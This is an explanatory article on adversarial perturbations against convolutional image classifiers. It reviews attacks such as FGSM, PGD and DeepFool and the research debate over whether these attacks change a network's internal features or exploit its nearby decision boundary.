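# Do Adversarial Perturbations Change a Convolutional Network's Features or Exploit Its Decision Boundary?

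## Adversarial perturbations and the parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. Given a photograph, it computes a score for every class in its training data (such as collie, ostrich or school bus) and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the photograph, often invisible to people, chosen to make the network return the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks are vulnerable to such changes, and named the altered images "adversarial examples".

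In one demonstration by Szegedy and colleagues, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, classified a set of photographs correctly but classified slightly altered copies of all of them as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise is much less effective. In their tests on handwritten digits, the perturbations made every answer wrong, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left half the answers correct, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

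Researchers agree that the effect is real but disagree about what happens inside the network when an attack works. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing what the layers compute.

### From pixels to a class

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, a plain example of a convolutional network. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The first convolutional layer slides 64 filters across the image, each a 3-by-3 window of weights learned in training. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values under the window, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's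 pattern. The 64 filters produce 64 feature maps, one per output channel.

The next layer applies its filters to those feature maps, so it responds to combinations of the patterns they record. Early layers tend to pick out edges and corners, and later ones larger and more abstract structures. VGG-16 has five pooling layers, one after every two or three convolutional layers. Each keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block of a map, which halves the map's width and height. After the last pooling layer, the maps have shrunk from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7 and the number of channels has grown from 64 to 512, so 25,088 numbers now represent the photograph.

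The next three layers are fully connected, meaning every output depends on every input. They turn the 25,088 numbers into 4,096, then 4,096 again, and finally 1,000 numbers called logits, one for each class in the ImageNet photo collection. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It keeps their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

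The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of images x that satisfy

f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0,

where f_i and f_j are the two logits. If i is the current class and j its rival, the difference on the left is the margin. It is positive as long as i wins, and an attack succeeds when it drives the margin against some rival below zero.

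### Where the encoder ends

One can cut this chain of layers at any point and write the network as one function applied to the result of another:

z(x) = h(φ(x)).

The encoder φ consists of the layers up to the cut and turns the image into features. The head h is everything after the cut and turns those features into the logits z. The decision boundary's counterpart at each cut is the set of feature vectors for which the two largest logits are equal.

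Researchers divide a convolutional network into a feature extractor and a head at different layers, depending on their purpose, because nothing in the network marks the right place for the cut. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, treated the first several layers as a general-purpose feature extractor and the rest as a predictor, which let them stitch the front of one network to the back of another. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, cut between the convolutional and fully connected layers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, left only the final layer in the head. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the features, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space. In ResNet-18, such a head computes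 1,000 logits from only 512 features.

Where an analyst divides the network into encoder and head can determine which part appears to fail. In VGG-16, a head that starts after the convolutional layers holds about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights, and its first two layers compute features of their own. If a perturbation barely changed the 25,088 outputs of the convolutional layers but scrambled the 4,096 activations that come next, an analyst who cuts after the convolutional layers would locate the failure in the head, while one who cuts before the last layer would locate it in the encoder. A claim that an attack "leaves the features intact" therefore means little unless it specifies the layer.

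### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Write the perturbed image as x + δ. The attacker wants δ to be small, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual ways to measure that:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

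The three measures can rank the same changes very differently. Brightening every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one step out of 255 gives an L0 size of 50,176 and an L∞ size of 0.004. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L0 size of 1 and an L∞ size of 1. The two changes have similar L2 sizes, 1.5 and 1.7. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. An attacker usually picks one measure and sets a limit ε on the size of δ.

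Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class, such as "ostrich".

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It borrows the machinery of training. Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives the true class y of image x a low probability. To do so it computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The attacker computes the slope with respect to each pixel value instead, keeps only its sign, and takes one step uphill:

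x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Each input value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack instead moves the values in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, an ε of 0.1 raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

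Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's robustness. Each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is a step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. Under an L∞ limit, that means resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. The attacker commonly starts from a random point within the limit and tries several starts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Stevinson and colleagues still rely on PGD in 2026, with 50 steps and five starts per image.

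To find the smallest perturbation δ that works, Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of δ plus a constant times the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited the number of pixels they changed to five, three or one, but not how much each could change. They searched with an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the output probabilities, and fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of ImageNet test images by changing a single pixel.

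Convolutional networks can be vulnerable before any training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that when the weights are random, a single gradient step very probably flips the network's answer. The step has an L2 length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image and d is the number of input values. For an image of VGG-16's input size, √d is about 388. The proof covers two-class networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions. This excludes VGG-16's ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, though Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work there.

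FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the one-pixel attack all target the network's output. Their formulas contain a loss, a logit or a probability, but no term for the feature maps. The gradient depends on both the encoder and the head. In Daniely and Mehalel's proof, it is the product of the head's weight vector and a matrix that records how strongly each feature responds to each input value. An attack's formula is therefore not enough to determine whether its success is due more to the encoder or to the head.

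### What the dispute is about

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin asked "which part of the CNN [convolutional neural network] is mainly affected by adversarial examples". They attacked VGG-16 with DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and compared heatmaps of the image regions behind the network's answer. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which depends on a class score, changed under attack, but those from their own Eigen-CAM, which uses only the convolutional features, hardly did. They inferred that the perturbation affects the fully connected layers more than the convolutional ones. They showed only two images, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

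An attack affects the two parts of the network by changing their activations, not their weights. To change the logits, it must change the features φ(x) wherever the network is divided, because the head receives only φ(x). People disagree about how large the change in the features is and whether it means the network detects something different in the image.

Two ways of speaking make this harder to follow than it has to be. One is to say that an attack moves or distorts the decision boundary. The boundary depends on the weights, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. The attack moves the image, and with it the image's features, relative to a boundary that stays put. Mądry and colleagues' formula for robust training keeps the two operations apart:

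min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, a search over images with θ held constant. The outer minimum is training, the only step that changes the boundary. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) illustrates the reverse of an ordinary attack by keeping the input fixed and changing the final layer's weights until the boundary reaches the input. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found that training on adversarial examples pushes it farther from the images and flattens it. The training method made more difference than the network's architecture or accuracy.

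The phrase "feature-space attack" can also mislead. It usually describes what the attacker chose to manipulate, not how the attack fools the network. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) split VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, partway through its convolutional layers and changed the mean and variance of each channel there, which roughly correspond to an image's style. A second network then turned the altered features back into a natural-looking picture. The attack reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet model hardened against pixel attacks to 1.25%. This shows that deliberately changing features can fool a network, but not that FGSM or PGD, which don't aim to change features, succeed in the same way. By Xu and colleagues' definition, an ordinary pixel attack is a special case of a feature-space attack, with an "encoder" that returns the pixels unchanged.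 They also report that their attack moved the features about as far as ordinary attacks do, or less, so the name doesn't indicate how much an attack changes the features.

Thirteen years after adversarial examples were discovered, Stevinson and colleagues still describe their mechanism as poorly understood. There are three competing positions. The feature-space account holds that attacks succeed mainly by substantially changing the internal features, so the head works normally but receives the wrong input. The decision-space account holds that the features change little and that attacks succeed mainly because the decision boundary lies so close to them. The third position is that both accounts describe the same displacement. The usual textbook explanation already combines the two accounts. For example, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026),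 a medical-imaging paper, describes a perturbation as shifting a data point through feature space, out of the decision region of its true class and into that of another.

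## The case that perturbations exploit the decision boundary

The decision-space account starts from the fact that a classifier that sums thousands of small terms can change its output even when no single term changes much. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel value by a weight and sum the results, then extended it to deep networks.

### Many small changes that add up

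Suppose the score w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to it. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to move every value by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, m is their average size and n is the number of inputs. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total grows with n.

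An image of VGG-16's input size has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model's weights all have size 0.01, and each value changes by an ε of 0.007 in the direction that raises the score. Each change then adds 0.00007 to the score, and together they add about 10.5. In a two-class model, that would move a score of −5, or 99.3% confidence in one class, to 5.5, or 99.6% confidence in the other. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.03. The aligned changes have √n times the effect of the random ones, where n is the number of values. Here that is about 388 times, which explains why random noise is such a poor attack.

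For a linear classifier, FGSM finds exactly this worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. With an ε of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. When they moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network (one built from piecewise linear units) followed straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. The network's mistakes also resembled a linear model's. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and a network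 whose units respond only near a stored point.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption of linearity and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. These results rule out strict linearity, but they are weaker evidence against the looser claim that the scores keep moving the same way along the path, since a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight.

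### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the linear picture into a way of estimating how far an image is from the nearest boundary. For a linear two-class score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and its distance from x is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

The shortest route runs straight along the weight vector, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

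r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) w.

If the score is 6 and the weight vector has length 3, the boundary is 2 units away. A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it repeatedly:

1. For every rival class, compute the margin and the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels.
2. Divide each margin by the length of its gradient. This gives the distance to that rival's boundary if the network were linear.
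3. Step to whichever boundary is nearest by this estimate.
4. Recompute everything at the new point, and repeat until the predicted class changes. Enlarge the total perturbation by 2% so that it lands across the boundary and not on it.

The nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the runner-up class. If the runner-up's score trails the predicted class's by 2, and the gradient of that gap has length 10, the boundary between them is 0.2 away. If another class trails by 5 but the gradient of its gap has length 50, its boundary is only 0.1 away, so DeepFool moves the input toward that one.

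On ImageNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.27% as long as the image in L2 norm for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The figures were 2.3% and 3.0% for two small CIFAR-10 networks, and 20% for a small convolutional network on MNIST. FGSM needed perturbations 13 and 25 times as long on the two ImageNet networks, though part of that gap arises because FGSM is designed to keep the L∞ norm small, not the L2 norm. DeepFool usually reached the decision boundary in fewer than three steps, which suggests that the networks are close to linear over such short distances. DeepFool can miss the nearest point on the boundary, so the true distances may be smaller.

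### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, agreed that the boundary lies close to the data but rejected the linear explanation of why. They pointed out that the attack's effect grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score it has to overcome. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled them looked equally strong. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Half of each image was noise and the other half was either black or white, so the only way to change the classification was to change the color of the plain half.

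Their alternative depends on directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose two classes differ along one direction, and all images have almost the same value along another. A classifier can put a large weight on the second direction without noticeably changing the score of any real image. But this makes the weight vector longer, which shrinks the distance from each image to the boundary, |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. The boundary has tilted until it runs almost alongside the data, so a small step along the second direction will cross it.

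The boundary can tilt sharply with almost no loss of accuracy. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance along the second direction is a millionth of that along the first, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. If the class averages differ only along the first direction, the same tilt reduces their distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

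To see whether training produces such tilts, Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs on 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was about 4° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. With the weakest penalties, the SVMs overfitted, and the perturbations that fooled them became faint and noise-like, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised from this resemblance that deep networks overfit in the same way, but they trained only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

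### What a boundary in image space leaves open

DeepFool's distances are distances between images, and that is the main weakness of this evidence. To a first approximation, the distance from an image x to the boundary is

margin / ‖J(x)ᵀg‖₂,

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the features, and the matrix J(x) records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. The head supplies g and the encoder supplies J(x). A boundary can therefore be close because the features have little room before they cross it, or because the encoder turns a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features. Only the former fits the decision-space account, and the distance alone cannot tell them apart.

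Tanay and Griffin's experiments include a case of the latter. Before training one SVM, they "whitened" the digits, a standard step that rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening acts as a fixed encoder here, and the SVM as the head. They chose the SVM's regularisation for the best accuracy, and its test error was 1.5%. Yet a change with a pixel distance of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to cause a misclassification, because whitening had hugely magnified directions in which the digits vary only through rounding error. In image space alone, the boundary appears tilted by 90°, but after whitening the same change is no longer tiny.

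The best reply is that the linear argument also applies to the head. The last layer of a typical classifier is a linear classifier that takes features as input instead of pixels. If an attack shifts many features slightly in the directions that favour the rival class, the logits can swap order even though no single feature has changed much. An attack can also succeed when there is no encoder to corrupt. Logistic regression has no encoder, and it misclassified 99% of the attacked digits.

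This reply shows that a head could fail on nearly intact features, but the argument is weaker deeper in the network. The advantage of coordinated changes over random ones grows with √n, where n is the number of values being changed. It is about 388 for VGG-16's pixels and 158 for the 25,088 outputs of its convolutional layers, but only 23 for the 512 features that feed the last layer of ResNet-18. The attacker also can't set those features directly and can only influence them by changing the image that the encoder processes. Determining whether heads do fail this way requires measurements inside the network, such as the Eigen-CAM heatmaps that hardly changed under attack, or tests of how much information about the original class survives in the attacked features.

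Goodfellow and colleagues also saw a problem with the features. Researchers often use the distance between two images' features to estimate how different the images look to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues called this estimate "clearly flawed" if images that look identical can end up in entirely different classes.

### Universal perturbations and curved boundaries

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images and adds the current perturbation v to each. If the network still gives its original answer, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that changes it, adds that step to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds a size limit. The algorithm stops once v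 fools the network on a chosen share of the set.

The perturbations were computed from 10,000 training images and could change each pixel value by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255. They changed the network's answer on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The rate for VGG-16 was 78.3%, near the bottom of that range. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled each of the other five networks on more than half the images. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled the network more than 30% of the time. The networks assigned most of the fooled images to a small number of "dominant" classes.

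Under an L2 limit, these perturbations had about 4% of an average image's length, roughly 15 to 20 times the relative size that DeepFool needed on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. Their success is still evidence against the idea that each image has its own accidental weak spot. If the boundary's position relative to one photograph were unrelated to its position relative to another, a perturbation built from some images should not transfer to thousands of others.

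Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later traced this to the boundary's curvature (summarised in Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*). An image 1 unit from a flat boundary can move sideways, parallel to the boundary, forever without crossing it. If the boundary instead curves around the image like a circle of radius 10, a sideways move crosses it after about 4.4 units, or sooner if the curve is tighter. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundary is almost flat in most directions but strongly curved in a few, and that many images share those few. A step along a shared curved direction should therefore carry many images across the boundary. They also found that DeepFool's perturbations lie disproportionately in the curved directions.

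Paiton and colleagues have since cast doubt on how earlier researchers computed curvature. They tested two published formulas on spheres, whose curvature is one divided by the radius. On a 10-dimensional sphere of radius 10, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis missed the correct value of 0.1 by about 150,000 on average. Paiton and colleagues allow that the earlier work may have been correct for the cases it studied. The earlier curvature values may be wrong, but the claim that images share a few sensitive directions has support that does not depend on them.

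### Vulnerable directions are also the useful ones

That support comes from Jetley and colleagues, who studied what convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet use the curved directions for. For each class in the smaller datasets, they used DeepFool to move images to the class's boundary, averaged the curvature there, and extracted the most curved directions. Each direction is a pattern that one can add to an image. Adding one pattern for "frog", a mild diamond striping, made a CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog. Subtracting the pattern worked about as well as adding it, and the choice of starting image made little difference.

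Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along selected directions. In many cases a few of the most curved directions per class were enough for the network to classify well, whereas the flattest directions were far less useful. The perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and the universal attack were concentrated in the same useful directions. When they restricted DeepFool to a chosen set of directions, it found small perturbations only where the set also captured what the network needed for classification. They got the same pattern when they used the main directions from a large collection of DeepFool perturbations instead of selecting directions by curvature.

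If this is right, a defence that discards the vulnerable directions must also lose accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations made for the original network fooled it on 41.65% of the images instead of all of them, but multiplying the perturbations by ten raised the rate to 88.30%. Even then, their norms averaged less than 2% of the images' norms.

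Along the directions where the networks were most vulnerable, they did almost equally well on training and test images. A gap between the two appeared only along directions where the networks were less vulnerable. This pattern counts against overfitting as the cause of the vulnerability, and is the reverse of what Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis predicts for deep networks.

Jetley and colleagues concluded that the fault lies in "the net's response to the features". By "features" they mean components of the image along particular directions, rather than the outputs of an encoder, and the "response" is that of the whole network, so their conclusion does not single out the head. A supporter of the feature-space account could accept all of their results. If the network uses diamond striping to recognize frogs, then adding stripes to a deer changes what the network detects.

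### Boundary measurements in 2026

Most earlier studies looked at the decision boundary in one or two directions at a time, but Paiton and colleagues mapped it in up to 50. For each of their CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's classification, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. They ran the search on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet.

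The ordinary ResNet-50 was vulnerable in many independent directions. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.25, equivalent to changing each of the image's 3,072 values by little more than one brightness step, cut its accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91% along the nearest direction and to 10.48% along the tenth-nearest. At a length of 0.5, its accuracy was zero along all ten, while the adversarially trained version kept 65.4% accuracy along its own nearest direction. Random mixtures of the 50 directions usually reached the boundary at only slightly greater distances. However, Paiton and colleagues could count only the crossings at valid pixel values, which were at least 40% of those they sampled for the ordinary network.

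These results contradict Szegedy and colleagues' original suggestion that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets, and fit Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that such examples fill broad, continuous regions. The boundary also curved more strongly within the vulnerable directions than within random ones, which supports the link between curvature and vulnerability, this time with a formula that passes the sphere test. Paiton and colleagues had to train networks with smooth activation functions to get well-defined curvatures, because a network with ReLU activations, such as VGG-16, has a boundary made of flat pieces.

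The decision-space account thus has better evidence in 2026 that the boundary is close to ordinary images in many directions. The new evidence does not show which part of the network puts the boundary there, because Paiton and colleagues measured distance and curvature in pixel space and treated each network as a single function. Their finding about adversarial training has the same limit, because such training normally adjusts the encoder and head weights together, and either change could have moved the boundary.

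## The case that perturbations change what the network detects

According to the feature-space account, a perturbation that is tiny in pixels can greatly change a network's internal activations. In the most direct demonstration, *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) made barely visible changes to one photograph so that the network's activations for it nearly matched those for an unrelated photograph.

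### Matching another image's features

The attack needs a source image I_s and a guide image I_g, such as photographs of a car and a dog. It searches for an image I that solves

minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖₂² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ,

where φₖ is the encoder up to layer k. The first part pulls the image's features towards the guide's, and the second keeps every pixel value within δ of the source. The formula contains no loss, logit or class label, so the head has no influence on the result. Sabour and colleagues usually set δ to 10 brightness steps out of 255, and found little or no visible trace of the guide in the altered photographs.

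They measured the match by dividing the distance between the altered image's features and the guide's by the distance between the source's features and the guide's. A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. At FC7, the 4,096-unit layer just before the logits in CaffeNet, the average ratio was 0.32 with a δ of 5 and 0.12 with a δ of 10. Earlier layers were harder to match, and at the second convolutional layer the ratio was 0.66 with a δ of 10 and 0.45 with a δ of 25.

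In a test on 100 random pairs, with FC7 as the target layer and a δ of 10, CaffeNet assigned the altered image to the guide's class 95% of the time and never to the source's class. In a similar test, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space in 71% of pairs. The altered image was also much closer to the guide than other images of the guide's class were to their own nearest neighbours.

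For these images, the feature-space account is hard to dispute, at least at FC7. The final layer receives almost the same input from the altered car as from the dog photograph, and it returns "dog". Moving the boundary would not help much, because a boundary separating the two would have to cut through the middle of the dog class.

Whether the network "detects" a dog is less clear. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on an untrained CaffeNet with random weights. The average ratio at FC7 was again 0.12 with a δ of 10 when those weights were orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of equal length), and 0.26 when they were ordinary random weights. An untrained network has not learned what a dog is, so the attack does not depend on meaningful activations. Sabour and colleagues suggested that the structure of deep networks may be partly responsible.

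They also tested whether Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument could explain the result. They replaced CaffeNet with its linear approximation around the source image and solved the same problem. The resulting images all stayed at least about 80% of the original distance from the guide. Perturbations that move the features as far as the original ones did therefore depend on the encoder's nonlinearity, unlike the small coordinated shifts in the linear argument.

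### "Features" that are not activations

Sabour and colleagues set out to change the features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied whether perturbations from ordinary PGD contain patterns that actually predict the class.

In their paper, a "feature" is any function that takes an image and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to average zero, a feature f is useful if

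E[y · f(x)] > 0,

meaning that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation the attacker may choose:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can turn it against the correct label.

This definition isn't tied to any layer. The margin between two logits is a function of the image, so it counts as a feature, and an attack that reverses the network's answer always reverses it. Evidence that attacks reverse predictive features is therefore not by itself evidence that they substantially change the activations at any particular layer.

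Ilyas and colleagues analysed how such features arise when each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose an image has two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the second measurement identifies the class correctly 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% for the first. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical image of the first class then scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering its second measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, which changes the predicted class.

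Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also puts a large weight on a direction in which the data hardly vary. Here, though, the classes really do differ along that direction, so the large weight is justified, and eliminating overfitting would not remove it. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in their Gaussian setting and for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. They also count the patterns that Jetley and colleagues found, such as the "frog" striping, as non-robust features.

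### Two ways to rebuild a training set

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets in two ways. The first used almost the same matching objective as Sabour and colleagues. For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels, by any amount within the valid range, until its activations just before the final layer matched those of x. They gave the resulting image the same label as x.

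Ilyas and colleagues did this once with an adversarially trained network and once with an ordinary one. With the ordinary network, the finished images tended to look more like the random starting image than like x, so their labels often seemed wrong. They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial training, and tested them on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and on images altered by attacks with an L2 limit of 0.25.

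| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Matched using the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Matched using the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% |

The third row shows that changing only the data can make an ordinarily trained network much more robust. The fourth shows that a network can reach nearly 88% accuracy after training on images whose labels often don't match their visible content.

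The second construction tests ordinary attacks more directly:

1. Take a training image of class y and choose a target class t.
2. Use PGD to perturb the image until an ordinary network classifies it as t. For CIFAR-10 the L2 limit was 0.5, equivalent to changing each value by about two brightness steps.
3. Label the perturbed image t.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

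To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, but the second network trained on it still classified ordinary photographs well above chance. When Ilyas and colleagues chose t at random, the second network's test accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. When they always chose the next class in the list, it was 43.7% and 64.4%. Random guessing would give about 10% and 11%. If the perturbations only exploited quirks in the first network's boundary, the second network should have learned nothing from them that helps with ordinary photographs.

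The random version is flawed because PGD can slightly strengthen visible patterns of the target class as well as hidden ones, and a network can learn from both. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that the visible patterns explain at least 23.5 percentage points of a network's 88% accuracy.

The next-class version avoids this problem because a network that learned from the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. If ships follow horses in the list of classes, every image labelled "ship" looks like a horse, so the network would label real horses as ships. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by also scoring the CIFAR-10 network against shifted labels, with every class replaced by the next one. Its answers matched the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network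 instead, 65.5% of answers matched the shifted labels and 5.8% matched the true ones. The useful information in the main experiment must therefore have come from the ordinary network's perturbations.

The best evidence that ordinary attacks change something meaningful is that a PGD perturbation towards "ship", besides fooling one network, contains patterns that help a new network recognise real ships.

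### Perturbations with nothing to teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without such patterns. Nakkiran's attack on a network f minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where t is the target class, y is the true class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other networks trained on the same data. The first term, which is all that ordinary targeted PGD minimises, pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second pushes the other ten towards the right one. The attack therefore has to avoid any pattern that would mislead all of the networks.

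With an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack fooled f 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as PGD (99.6%). But it made a freshly trained network choose the target class only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for PGD. Under an L2 limit of 2.5, the rates on fresh networks were 1.7% for this attack and 82.5% for PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on the relabelled L∞ perturbations from PGD reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, but one trained on the new perturbations reached only 2.5%. For L2 perturbations, the accuracies were 33.2% and 2.8%. The networks trained on the new perturbations had instead learned the visible content, since 75.9% (L∞) and 70.8% (L2) of their answers matched the shifted labels. Nakkiran concluded that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well".

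Nakkiran also built a dataset that should have no vulnerable directions. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability here came from overfitting, as Tanay and Griffin would expect.

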